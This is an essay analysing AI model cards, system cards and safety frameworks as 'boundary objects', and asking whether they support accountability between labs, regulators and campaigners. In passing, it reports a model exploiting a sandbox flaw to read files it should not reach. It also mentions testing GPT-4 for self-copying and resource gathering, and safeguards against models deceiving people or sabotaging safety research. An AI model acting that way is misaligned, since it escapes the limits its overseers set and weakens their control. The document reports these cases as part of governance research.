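# Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks as boundary objects between AI labs and regulators

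## What a boundary object is, and what accountability requires

Companies that develop large AI models publish safety documents that describe what a model can do, how the company tested it, and what the company will do if the tests reveal something dangerous. The main kinds are *model cards*, *system cards* and *safety frameworks*. Engineers read them before building on a model, and campaigners read them to check up on the company. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

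These readers often disagree about what a document means, but they mostly keep using it anyway. Sociologists of science call such a thing a *boundary object*: several groups use it, it is flexible enough to suit each of them, and they all still recognise it as the same thing. That flexibility was helpful in the museum where the idea originated, but it is less clearly helpful when one group wants to hold another to what it wrote.

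OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 together with a system card. In May, it had published the Frontier Governance Framework, which committed it to assigning every new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. The Astra card contains no tiers, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI had graded the model under a different policy, its Preparedness Framework, and put it in the top category for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that watches AI companies, took the card as evidence that OpenAI had broken its commitment and therefore the law. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" of its compliance and named its system cards among the places where it shares its findings.

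Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, tried to compare that month's new models and found that labs often test different things, or report the same benchmark under different settings. Readers making that kind of comparison need to know the test settings but have little use for a risk tier.

All of these people agree on which document they have and how it is worded, but they disagree about its purpose and therefore about what would count as an omission.

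### The museum at Berkeley

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how people with different goals manage to do science together, using the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at the University of California, Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939 as its case.

Joseph Grinnell, the museum's first director, wanted evidence for a theory of how changing environments drive natural selection. Darwin had made selection the chief mechanism by which organisms adapt but had written little about the environmental forces behind it. Grinnell needed comparable records, collected over decades, of which animals lived where, at what hour and in what season. Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, had founded the museum in 1908 and paid for nearly everything in it. She saw California's wildlife disappearing and wanted a record of it, but took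 little interest in Grinnell's theory.

The amateur collectors enjoyed camping and outwitting animals, and they wanted professional scientists to take their conservation work seriously. Backwoods trappers wanted money. The university's administrators wanted prestige and donations, and valued the museum accordingly, which annoyed Alexander. (Grinnell advised her, in a letter of 1911, to allow for the university president's "limitations".)

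No group converted the others to its own view. The groups pooled only the parts of the work that the shared records depended on and otherwise left each other alone. They traded cash for furs, scientific classification for donated specimens, and prestige for funding. Star and Griesemer draw a general conclusion that has led to the concept being used far outside zoology: "Consensus is not necessary for cooperation nor for the successful conduct of work."

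Star and Griesemer were responding to an older model from Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law, in which a scientific entrepreneur recruits allies by recasting their concerns in terms of the entrepreneur's own project, until everyone has to pass through a point the entrepreneur controls. They accepted much of this model but objected that it describes recruitment from one entrepreneur's point of view. At Berkeley, several groups were trying to recruit one another at the same time, and unless they used coercion, each had to leave the others' interests intact to keep them as allies.

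In their account, this was possible because some things could belong to several *social worlds* at once. A social world is a group with its own shared work, aims and vocabulary. These things, called boundary objects, are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites". Boundary objects are also defined as weakly structured in common use and strongly structured when one group uses them at its own site.

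The state of California is the clearest example. When the groups talked to each other, "California" needed to mean little more than an outline on a map. The amateurs and conservationists filled in that outline with campsites, trails and good places to collect, while the biologists used shaded bands of "life zones", an abstract ecological concept. Both maps had the same border, but each was exact in its own way and probably not much help to the other group.

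Star and Griesemer found four types of boundary object at the museum:

- A *repository* is an ordered pile of things under a standard index, such as a library or the museum itself. People take what they need from it without first having to settle their differences of purpose.
- An *ideal type* is a description that fits no single case accurately and is useful because it is fairly vague. Their example is the species. No actual specimen matches the concept, yet collectors and theorists could both talk in terms of it.
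- *Coincident boundaries* belong to objects with the same outline and different contents, like the two maps of California.
- A *standardised form* lets scattered people report in the same way. The museum gave its amateurs a form to fill in whenever they obtained an animal, so that the information would survive the journey to Berkeley unchanged.

The list is not exhaustive, and real cases mix the types.

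The explanation depends as much on Grinnell's strict rules about procedure as on boundary objects. He told collectors to number everything from one expedition in a single series, whether it was a skin, a nest or a road-kill. They were to record the altitude and county of each capture, write full notes even where the information seemed worthless, and "attend minutely to proper punctuation". He considered any fact or specimen that was out of order to be lost.

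These rules were strict but simple. Amateurs could follow them without knowing any evolutionary theory, because the rules covered how to collect, not what the collecting was for. Collectors who wanted the museum's money or scientific recognition had to send in material that met the rules. Star and Griesemer describe this requirement as a mesh, which Grinnell kept wide enough that ordinary people could collect acceptable material on a camping trip. Participants could disagree about what a specimen was for largely because they agreed on how to label it.

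Star and Griesemer call their discussion suggestive and concede that it leans towards management, since the archives preserve Grinnell's and Alexander's letters and much less from anyone below them. For instance, the study reports the trappers' view of the rules through Alexander's complaint that the extra care in skinning "frets them". Cooperation may therefore have seemed less smooth to the trappers than to the director.

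Not every shared thing is a boundary object. The study mentions other ways to deal with conflicting views, including coercion, silencing and imposing one group's representations on the rest (later critics of the concept emphasize these much more). It also lists, among the logically possible solutions, a lowest common denominator that meets each group's minimum demands, which a document could do by containing very little.

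### What later users left out

The idea spread widely, but many who borrowed it took only the part about different groups reading the same thing differently. *Data Cards* (2022), for example, which proposes summaries of datasets, presents its cards as boundary objects and stresses their "high degree of interpretive flexibility". Star had earlier come to think that this emphasis distorted the concept. *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (Star 2010), the French version of "This Is Not a Boundary Object", counts three components in the original concept, of which interpretive flexibility is only one.

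Another condition is the structure of the work itself, meaning what information the groups need and how they have arranged to get it. *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, a university guide to the concept, describes this condition as a specific requirement for information and work that the groups share even though their interests differ. A poem can be read in many ways, but it is not a boundary object because nobody needs it to do joint work.

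The remaining component of a boundary object is movement between the loose version that everyone shares and the tailored versions each group makes for itself. Grinnell's staff turned labels and field notes into checklists of species, and checklists into ecological maps. They also had to keep the labels in a form amateurs could fill in the following season. Star argues that people often mistake this movement for flexibility of meaning, and that the concept is not useful at every scale or without the whole model.

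To call a system card a boundary object, one would have to show that a company, a regulator and a campaigner understand it differently, that they need it for interdependent work, and that each turns the shared text into something more exact for its own use. A regulator might turn it into a compliance checklist, for example, and a customer might use it to decide where to deploy the model. Different understandings are easy to show, but the other two conditions make the standard much harder for safety documents to meet.

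In a passage from the 2010 article that Moore quotes, Star observed that someone, often an administrator or a regulator, eventually tries to control the movement between an object's loose and tailored versions by standardising the object so that the two become equivalent. An agency that tells every company to use the same headings and risk categories is doing roughly this. Readers then lose some of the looseness that let them share the document, but they can see when something has been left out. The Midas Project could point to missing tiers in the Astra card only because OpenAI had already written down four categories and three tiers.

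### Accountability as a relation

Grinnell also answered to Alexander, who approved spending in minute detail, reviewed budget reports and staff productivity, and could fire people. As far as the study describes it, she exercised this oversight through reports and correspondence, while specimens, field notes and maps served the joint work. With AI models, outsiders want the same few documents to serve both oversight and joint work.

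In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrow meaning for it. Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

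A later article, Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this *mechanism* from accountability as a *virtue*, the quality people praise in organisations that behave accountably. A company can show much of this virtue even when the mechanism is largely absent.

The narrow definition excludes transparency alone, because a company can publish to the whole world without any particular body being in a position to examine what it published. It also excludes arrangements in which a forum can read but not ask questions. Some scholars would count reporting, justifying and debating as sufficient, but Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even if none is ever imposed, separates being held to account from handing out information without commitment.

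The definition is otherwise broad. The obligation can be informal or voluntary. Consequences include fines, a resignation or a badly damaged public image, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, exposes waste and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister. Under this definition, a group like the Midas Project can contribute to accountability by questioning a company and judging it in public, while California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Forlini. Still, Bovens was wary of treating interest groups as full forums, because they often have no power to sanction and it may be unclear exactly whom the actor is reporting to.

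Bovens had public authorities in mind, and an AI company has no minister whom parliament can summon. His definition still applies reasonably well, because it describes a relation rather than a type of organisation. The *problem of many eyes* also applies. This is Bovens's term for the difficulty an organisation faces when it answers to several forums that want different information and apply different standards of good conduct. Boundary objects address the same situation, seen here from the side of the organisation being held to account. A company in this position has an obvious reason to write one document that all its forums can accept, and a vague document is the easiest kind to write for that purpose.

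There is a simple argument that this vagueness defeats accountability. To judge an actor, a forum has to compare the actor's conduct with a standard. If the standard comes from the actor's own text, and that text allows many readings, then some reading will fit almost anything the actor did, and the actor can choose that reading afterwards.

But the argument also assumes that the actor gets to choose what the text means. Courts routinely apply loose phrases like "reasonable care", and those phrases bind people because the defendant does not have the last word on their meaning. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous type because courts work from detailed standards. He counts precedent among the sources of those standards, so some of the detail comes from earlier judges deciding what a rule means. A flexible text may therefore be compatible with accountability, provided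 that someone other than its author can settle its meaning when the author is held to account.

### The three documents, and four questions to ask of them

A *model card* is a structured document that describes what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the format, intended it to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *What's documented in AI?* (2024) lists readers who range from developers and students to policymakers and the people a model affects. Companies still issue model cards. OpenAI published one in November 2026 for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026), welcomed it as information that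 specialists need to use such a tool effectively.

A *system card* is longer, is usually released with the model, and covers the model as part of the product people will use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025) describes both the model's safety training and safeguards outside the model, such as a sandbox (a closed-off environment) for the agent and settings that control its network access. Both kinds of card mainly describe how developers trained or tested a system and contain few rules for how it must behave, a limitation that *Policy Cards* (2025) aims to address.

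A *safety framework* is a standing policy that covers models the developer has not built yet. In it, the developer names *capability thresholds*, or levels of dangerous ability, and commits to stronger safeguards or a halt if a model reaches one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a company that borrows from it starts from an outline with official origins.

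The four types of boundary object in the museum study fit these documents only loosely. A model card comes closest to a standardised form. A capability threshold looks more like an ideal type, because its wording is broad enough to suit every company's tests. Such broad wording also means that a company can seldom be caught violating the threshold.

Four questions follow from all this, and they apply to any safety document:

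1. Who uses it, and for what work?
2. What stays fixed from one reader to the next?
3. What varies?
4. Who decides when two readings conflict?

The opening question comes from Star's insistence on shared work, and asking it keeps us from calling any widely read text a boundary object. The fixed part may be the wording, or it may be a procedure, as it was with Grinnell's labels. For example, a rule about which tests to run and how to report them could stay the same while readers argue over the results. The part that varies may be harmless, as with the two maps, or it may be what a company promised.

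Deciding between readings mattered less at Berkeley, where a collector and a biologist could disagree about the purpose of a specimen for thirty years without much harm to either. It mattered more when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating a model as High capability in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project then argued that the Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against a model rated High, in case it deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misinterpreted the framework, though the wording was "ambiguous" and the company had tried to clarify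 what it meant in the same system card.

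## Model cards and data cards: documents designed for many readers

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Customers could hardly have known this in advance, because models came with very little information about how well they worked and for whom. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) used Buolamwini's discovery to argue that models needed better documentation.

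"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that developers publish a short record with every model they release. The record has nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Developers were to report errors separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations of groups, since a good average can hide serious failures for some of them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory, but the judges still concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women, because it hired many women and many Black people.

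According to the proposal, a card will mean something different to each of seven kinds of reader. An organisation might use it to choose a model, a software developer to design a product around the model's weaknesses, and a policymaker to understand how the model could fail people. Someone harmed by the model might use it to seek a remedy. The other three are machine learning practitioners, developers of competing models, and individuals who know enough to adapt a model.

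Mitchell and colleagues' discussion of error rates suggests how one model card could serve readers with opposed interests. People who run a surveillance system worry most about missing a target, while people under surveillance worry most about false alarms. The paper recommended that a card list every error rate and explain which ones the developers had prioritised. Both groups could then use the same table without agreeing about surveillance.

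But little besides the headings has to stay the same from one card to the next. Developers may adapt the sections to the model and the audience, and may keep training data and proprietary methods private. Nobody has the job of rejecting a bad model card, the way Grinnell could reject a badly labelled specimen. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card depends on its writer's integrity. They thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading cards, at least in the near term, and recommended using cards alongside outside audits and "adversarial testing", in which people try to make a model fail.

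### One sentence, three readers

One of the proposal's two sample cards describes a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit. The classifier scores online comments by how likely people are to find them toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the card shows that the fifth version treated them more fairly. The card's section on intended use includes the sentence "Not intended for fully automated moderation."

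An engineer building a comment system would read the sentence as a requirement that the software send high-scoring comments to a person instead of deleting them. She would still have to choose the score at which this happens. The card helps little with that choice, because its metric measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments without setting a cut-off.

A purchasing officer at a city council would use the same sentence to question the vendor and plan the budget. If the council has to employ moderators, it will spend more than the product's price. The officer might also require in the contract that the vendor leave automatic deletion switched off.

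A regulator investigating a website that used the classifier to delete lawful posts would read the sentence as evidence about who was responsible. The developer had warned against this use, so the website's operator could not easily claim ignorance. The regulator might also ask the developer why it supplied the classifier to a customer with no moderators when it had foreseen the problem.

These readings are compatible until someone asks what "fully" means. The website might have employed one moderator who approved thousands of deletions an hour without reading them. An engineer can avoid the question by designing for proper review, but the regulator has to decide whether this was fully automated moderation, and the card doesn't define the term. The word "intended" is also a problem because it describes the developer's purpose and doesn't forbid anything.

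### Designing a boundary object on purpose

Mahima Pushkarna, Oddur Kjartansson and Andrew Zaldivar, who had also worked on the model card proposal, set out to make a boundary object. For *Data Cards*, they spent two years working with 12 teams at one large technology company to produce 22 cards that describe datasets. They also surveyed 191 people at the company, asking what those people needed to know, and brought together 30 of its experts for three days. The experts quickly thought of examples of bad documentation but could not name any excellent ones.

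The template has questions about each topic at three levels of detail. For sensitive information about people, the "telescope" question is whether the dataset contains any, the "periscope" question is whether the team collected it intentionally, and the "microscope" question is why it is there and how it might affect use of the dataset. Readers can stop at the outline or continue to the specialist's explanation, which makes the template a serious attempt at the movement between loose and tailored versions that Star considered essential. Teams found the microscope questions the hardest to answer because they had to put into words what they had only known tacitly, but those answers helped readers most in assessing risk.

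One of the two case studies concerns a set of 30,000 photographs in which annotators had marked people's apparent gender and age. In the card, nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers elsewhere in the company asked whether this was acceptable. They learned that high numbers of unknowns were fairly normal for such datasets, partly because many of the people each took up less than 1% of the picture. The team then added a section and some charts to explain this.

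The 40% figure comes close to being a boundary object in Star's full sense. Two groups understood it differently, needed each other's knowledge to finish a shared task, and ended up with something more exact. But both groups worked for the same company and could talk to each other. An outsider would have had to guess what the figure meant, unless the team agreed to answer questions.

In the other case, a team built a dataset of biographies to study how translation models handle gender. Writing the card took about 20 hours and made the team rethink some of its decisions, including what it meant by gender. This benefit came from writing the card and discussing it with experts, and would have been much the same if no regulator ever read it.

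Pushkarna and colleagues describe their evidence as "qualitative and anecdotal". They list policy specialists among the possible readers, but the closest they came to testing this was a focus group of nine outsiders, some from policy and law, who marked up printed drafts. The producers of the photograph dataset had no access to its later users, although some of those users reported that the card was useful. The designers also decided that ordinary users of AI products needed a different kind of explanation, and recommended data cards only for readers who could call on technical expertise. Data cards were flexible enough for many professional groups partly because their designers had excluded the public.

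Even inside the company, cards with the same headings could be unreliable. Teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset and edited it, which carried errors from one card into the next. Some deleted questions that seemed irrelevant, or wrote "N/A" when they were unsure.

Hugging Face, which runs the leading public library of downloadable AI models, had the same ambition for model cards. Its *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), which Mitchell co-wrote after joining the company, describes them as having "the potential to serve as boundary objects". It defines a boundary object as a single document accessible to people with different backgrounds and goals. This definition is much easier to satisfy than Star's, because it requires no shared work or tailored versions. The guidebook acknowledges that it is difficult for one document to serve so many purposes.

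Its evidence is slight. Hugging Face's *User Studies* lists eight respondents: two machine learning engineers, a developer advocate, a lawyer, a policy manager, an executive assistant, a research intern and someone responsible for monetisation. They said the section on bias, risks and limitations was among the first they would read and among the hardest to write. One complained, in comments collected in Hugging Face's *Appendix*, that cards contain information for so many audiences that they are difficult to explore with a particular use in mind. The company suggested adding a switch that would show each audience a different view.

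Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues found a similar problem in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) when they showed several formats to 30 people, ten of them experts and the rest analysts with no formal training in the field. One expert, a policy researcher, called the standard card "fantastic for an engineer" but was not sure what the client would need. Another thought it looked like the summary of an academic paper.

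### What developers fill in

According to Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a complete card needs contributions from a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", who understands how technology and society affect each other over time. Most cards fall well short of this standard.

For *What's documented in AI?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues collected every model on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or about 43%, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each card contained:

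| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model. This helps engineers who want to reproduce or adapt it, but a purchasing officer looking for reasons not to buy would find little in the typical card. Developers who reported test results tended to give a single average for the whole dataset, so the cards often lacked the breakdown by group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted. Software automatically filled in about 85% of the environmental sections.

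The limitations sections of popular models' cards also often contain legal-style disclaimers. Of the top 100 cards that had such a section, 89% included a disclaimer, compared with 12% of all cards with a limitations section. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how easily anyone can download and deploy the models, which makes explicit warnings more necessary.

They also tried to measure whether a detailed card affects a model's downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the researchers compared downloads over the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group.

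The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. That explanation is not very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and the holiday fell within three weeks of both. At best the experiment suggests that cards can make models more popular. It could not show whether anyone who downloaded a model paid attention to its limitations.

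Cards have since become much more common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, about 25 times as many as in 2022, and found that 67% had a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had no card.

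However, half of the cards that Laufer and colleagues analysed had fewer than about 240 words. Cards for adapted models are on average about half as long as those for the original models, and some 30% of them contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Much of the information therefore disappears when someone else adapts a model. Grinnell designed his forms to prevent this kind of loss.

Estimates of how much safety information remains vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 75% of their 500 models, but they searched for keywords, and many of the passages were general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content". These warnings seldom explained how the model had been tested or when its safeguards failed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 cards covered the model's architecture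 and evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% covered uses the model was unsuitable for.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, got a much lower figure. They ran an automated tool on 97,940 models to build an inventory of each one, including its licence, data and limitations. The basic fields that identify a model were always complete, but the fields that should come from the model card were 19.5% complete on average. The tool could easily have missed information that developers wrote in ordinary prose, so the cards are probably less empty than this figure suggests, but it does show how little of their content a regulator could collect automatically.

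Findings agree more closely on which subjects developers neglect. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) derives 43 requirements from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and existing cards. It finds that developers concentrate on capability and reliability and tend to overlook explainability, user autonomy and fairness. Fairness between groups was the main reason for inventing the model card.

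The most widely used models do not consistently have better cards. In the 2022 data, the top 100 cards were longer and more complete than average. Within the top 500 of 2026, however, Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation. The developer's identity explained the differences better, with Meta and Google using many more safety terms than Alibaba's Qwen team.

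A card also doesn't usually limit what people may do with a model. Chae and colleagues distinguish the card, which informs, from the acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, and the licence, which has legal force. Only 21% of the cards they studied mentioned a use policy, and 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licences that allow almost any use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the cards nor the licences refer to it, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that users had no real chance to notice. If Jigsaw's sentence about automated moderation appeared in the card of a model with a permissive licence, it would be advice that a customer could ignore without breaking any agreement, though a regulator might still want to know why.

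### What lawyers and campaigners thought of the cards

Most of this research measures cards without asking the outsiders who are supposed to benefit from them. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) asked such outsiders for their views in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* They searched for government agencies and civil society organisations that examine AI systems in use, identified staff who worked on policy or advocacy, and added academics who had advised governments on regulation. They emailed 34 people and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 23 who replied, 19 took part in hour-long online sessions between July and October 2023. Thirteen came from civil society and six from law or regulation.

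Each session had three activities. Participants first imagined an ideal document and the questions about a model it should answer. They then chose one of five real document types (Google's Model Cards and Data Cards, Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets and Transparency Notes, and Meta's System Cards) and thought aloud as they read a completed example. Finally, the researchers described hypothetical scenarios to draw out ideas for holding companies accountable for their systems.

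Kawakami and colleagues sorted the participants' concerns into four barriers:

- Companies treat the people affected by a system as secondary readers.
- They publish documents for models that make them look good.
- They, and others, rely too much on transparency to bring about change.
- They use the documents to pass responsibility for safe use to somebody else.

Participants' complaint about affected people was partly about jargon, but they also thought the documents covered the wrong questions. Model cards grew out of the discovery that face recognition worked badly for some groups, so they report accuracy for each group. A civil society researcher welcomed this, but pointed out that many community organisations feared surveillance itself: "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better." A lawyer who read a face recognition card objected that it separated the model from its uses, "which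 is where the harms happen".

Participants suspected that companies would showcase their most respectable models and keep quiet about those most in need of outside criticism. They recognised that companies had reasons to do this, since listing a harmful use shows that the company knew about the harm, and its lawyers may worry about liability. That worry is sensible because a regulator could use Jigsaw's sentence as evidence. Companies will be less willing to write down a warning the more useful it is as evidence.

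A lawyer who read Microsoft's note on a sentiment analysis product found the product's stated limitations so serious that disclosing them seemed inadequate while the company kept selling it. Another participant thought a thin document could help rush the release of powerful technology by getting "the boxes checked".

The concern about responsibility came from wording that other readers might find helpful. The Transparency Note opens by saying it will help readers understand the choices "system owners can make" and how these affect the system's behaviour. An engineer could read this as an introduction to the settings. One campaigner saw it as a "red flag" because it seemed to make the customer responsible for safe use. The campaigner wanted to know what choices Microsoft had made. A clearer explanation would not help much, since the campaigner understood the wording and objected to the division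 of labour it implied. The sentence in the Jigsaw card is open to the same objection.

Participants nevertheless thought that the documents made a valuable contribution to AI governance, and many of their suggestions were for more disclosure. They wanted cards for unfinished models, so that outsiders could still influence the result. They also wanted to know who had defined the problem that a model was meant to solve and how much its data labellers had earned. Some considered transparency a politically safe first step that companies, governments and campaigners could agree on, and one researcher called it "the least controversial thing" anyone could ask for. This resembles the lowest common denominator in Star and Griesemer's list.

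The sample has limits. Sixteen of the 19 participants were in the United States. The researchers were working at Microsoft, which had produced two of the five document types, and some people refused to take part because they objected to research funded by a technology company. Kawakami and colleagues therefore suspect that their participants were unusually sympathetic to the industry's efforts, which makes the participants' criticisms more striking.

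More importantly here, the study recorded opinions about sample documents, which participants were not using to decide a case or enforce a rule. The law and regulation group were lawyers who had worked on AI regulation as practitioners or scholars, and were not necessarily officials.

### Readers inside government

Later studies include a few officials. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard way to report the circumstances of an AI evaluation, draws on interviews with nine people, including one government policymaker who works on evaluations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on 12 interviews, at least two of them with people who test AI systems at a North American government agency. Their testing is meant to inform policymakers and the public, but the agency has no regulatory powers. Both projects used the interviews to help develop a new kind of card. The interviews can show what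 officials would like to read, but they do not document how a regulator made a decision that depended on an existing card.

The closest thing to a study of everyday government use is *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which is about purchasing. It examines the AI FactSheet, a form in which vendors describe their products to public agencies in the GovAI Coalition. The study draws on 20 hours of interviews with people who submit or use the forms, an analysis of completed forms, and participation in a workshop. As the title suggests, a vendor filling in the form is also trying to make a sale. But the purchasing officer has some of the power that Grinnell had over his collectors, because an agency that finds a form incomplete can send it back or decline to buy.

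## System cards: what a release document says, and when it is owed

Most readers of a system card, unlike a purchasing officer, have no leverage over the company that wrote it. The company decides what goes into the card, and for several years it could also decide whether and when to publish one.

### How the card grew

Meta gave the format its name in February 2022, when it published a trial card explaining how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. A feed depends on many models working together, and Meta argued that describing any single one would explain little about the result. It wanted people with no technical training to understand the card.

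OpenAI used the same name for a different kind of document. Its system card for GPT-4, from March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and dealt mostly with how the model might do harm. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, and it printed some of an early version's answers beside those of the released version. One group, which later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to reveal the model's size or how it had assembled the training data, citing competition and safety. Unlike most developers on Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote about risk and said little about training, and the other leading companies gradually did the same.

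The cards also kept getting longer. By June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had reached 319 pages.

### Three companies, three formats

Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which blocks fewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the new card section by section. It follows much the same plan as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which appeared on 1 September and has about 210 pages:

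| Part of the September card | Pages (approx.) |
|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risks under Anthropic's safety framework | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 14 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 13 |
| Alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) | 49 |
| Welfare of the model itself | 27 |
| Capabilities | 40 |

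The last 45 pages, which many safety researchers could skip, are mostly benchmark results. Customers use these results to choose between models and could skip the first 165 pages.

Google splits the same material between documents. Its model cards are short, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says they provide "essential information". In the earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company hoped that extra detail about training data and intended uses would help developers build on the model. According to Google DeepMind's safety page, the full results of the risk tests are in a separate safety report. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to at least 92 pages and follows the structure of the company's safety framework. It covers three kinds of misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation) and then the risk that people lose control of the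 model.

OpenAI publishes its system cards as web pages and sometimes revises them after release. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later, adding that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. OpenAI also has a short public summary of Astra's safety results, which refers readers to the full card at the end.

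The companies also report outside testing differently. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. It names several of the organisations that contributed the others, including METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and discloses that one outside partner caught the model exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have reached. In the Argon report, Google gives independent testing its own heading under each of the three kinds of misuse. Each of these sections is about a page long, which leaves little room to describe what the outside testers did and found. Google's own assessment of manipulation takes up eleven pages.

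Star expected each group to make its own precise version of a shared object. With system cards, developers do much of this work for their readers. They write the executive summary for people in a hurry and the short card for engineers, so they also choose which qualifications to drop.

The summary and body of a system card sometimes disagree. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", meaning that it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the body, Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes that threshold, and says it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. An official who read only the summary would think Anthropic had found the capability, while a researcher who read the body would learn that the classification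 was a precaution.

The June card made a plainer mistake. Its summary described the risk from a misaligned model as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" after publication. In September, the company reported that the risk had risen from very low to low. Anyone who had kept the original June summary would have seen "low" both times and concluded that the risk had not changed.

### The precaution of May 2025

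Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which it had never used before. Its safety framework required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this threshold, but could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution and continued studying the question. It did rule out the next level up, and it decided that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, did not need the new safeguards.

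The decision rested on a good deal of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers' published reports on such tests, counts more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical risk on pages 88 to 103 of the card. In one, volunteers drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

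A customer that sells software to biology laboratories would read Anthropic's decision as a sign that the model might refuse more requests. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic expected them to affect only a narrow set of topics. The customer can check this by asking the model a few hundred ordinary laboratory questions. If the model refuses many of them, Anthropic's description was wrong, and the customer can show this without taking a position on weapons.

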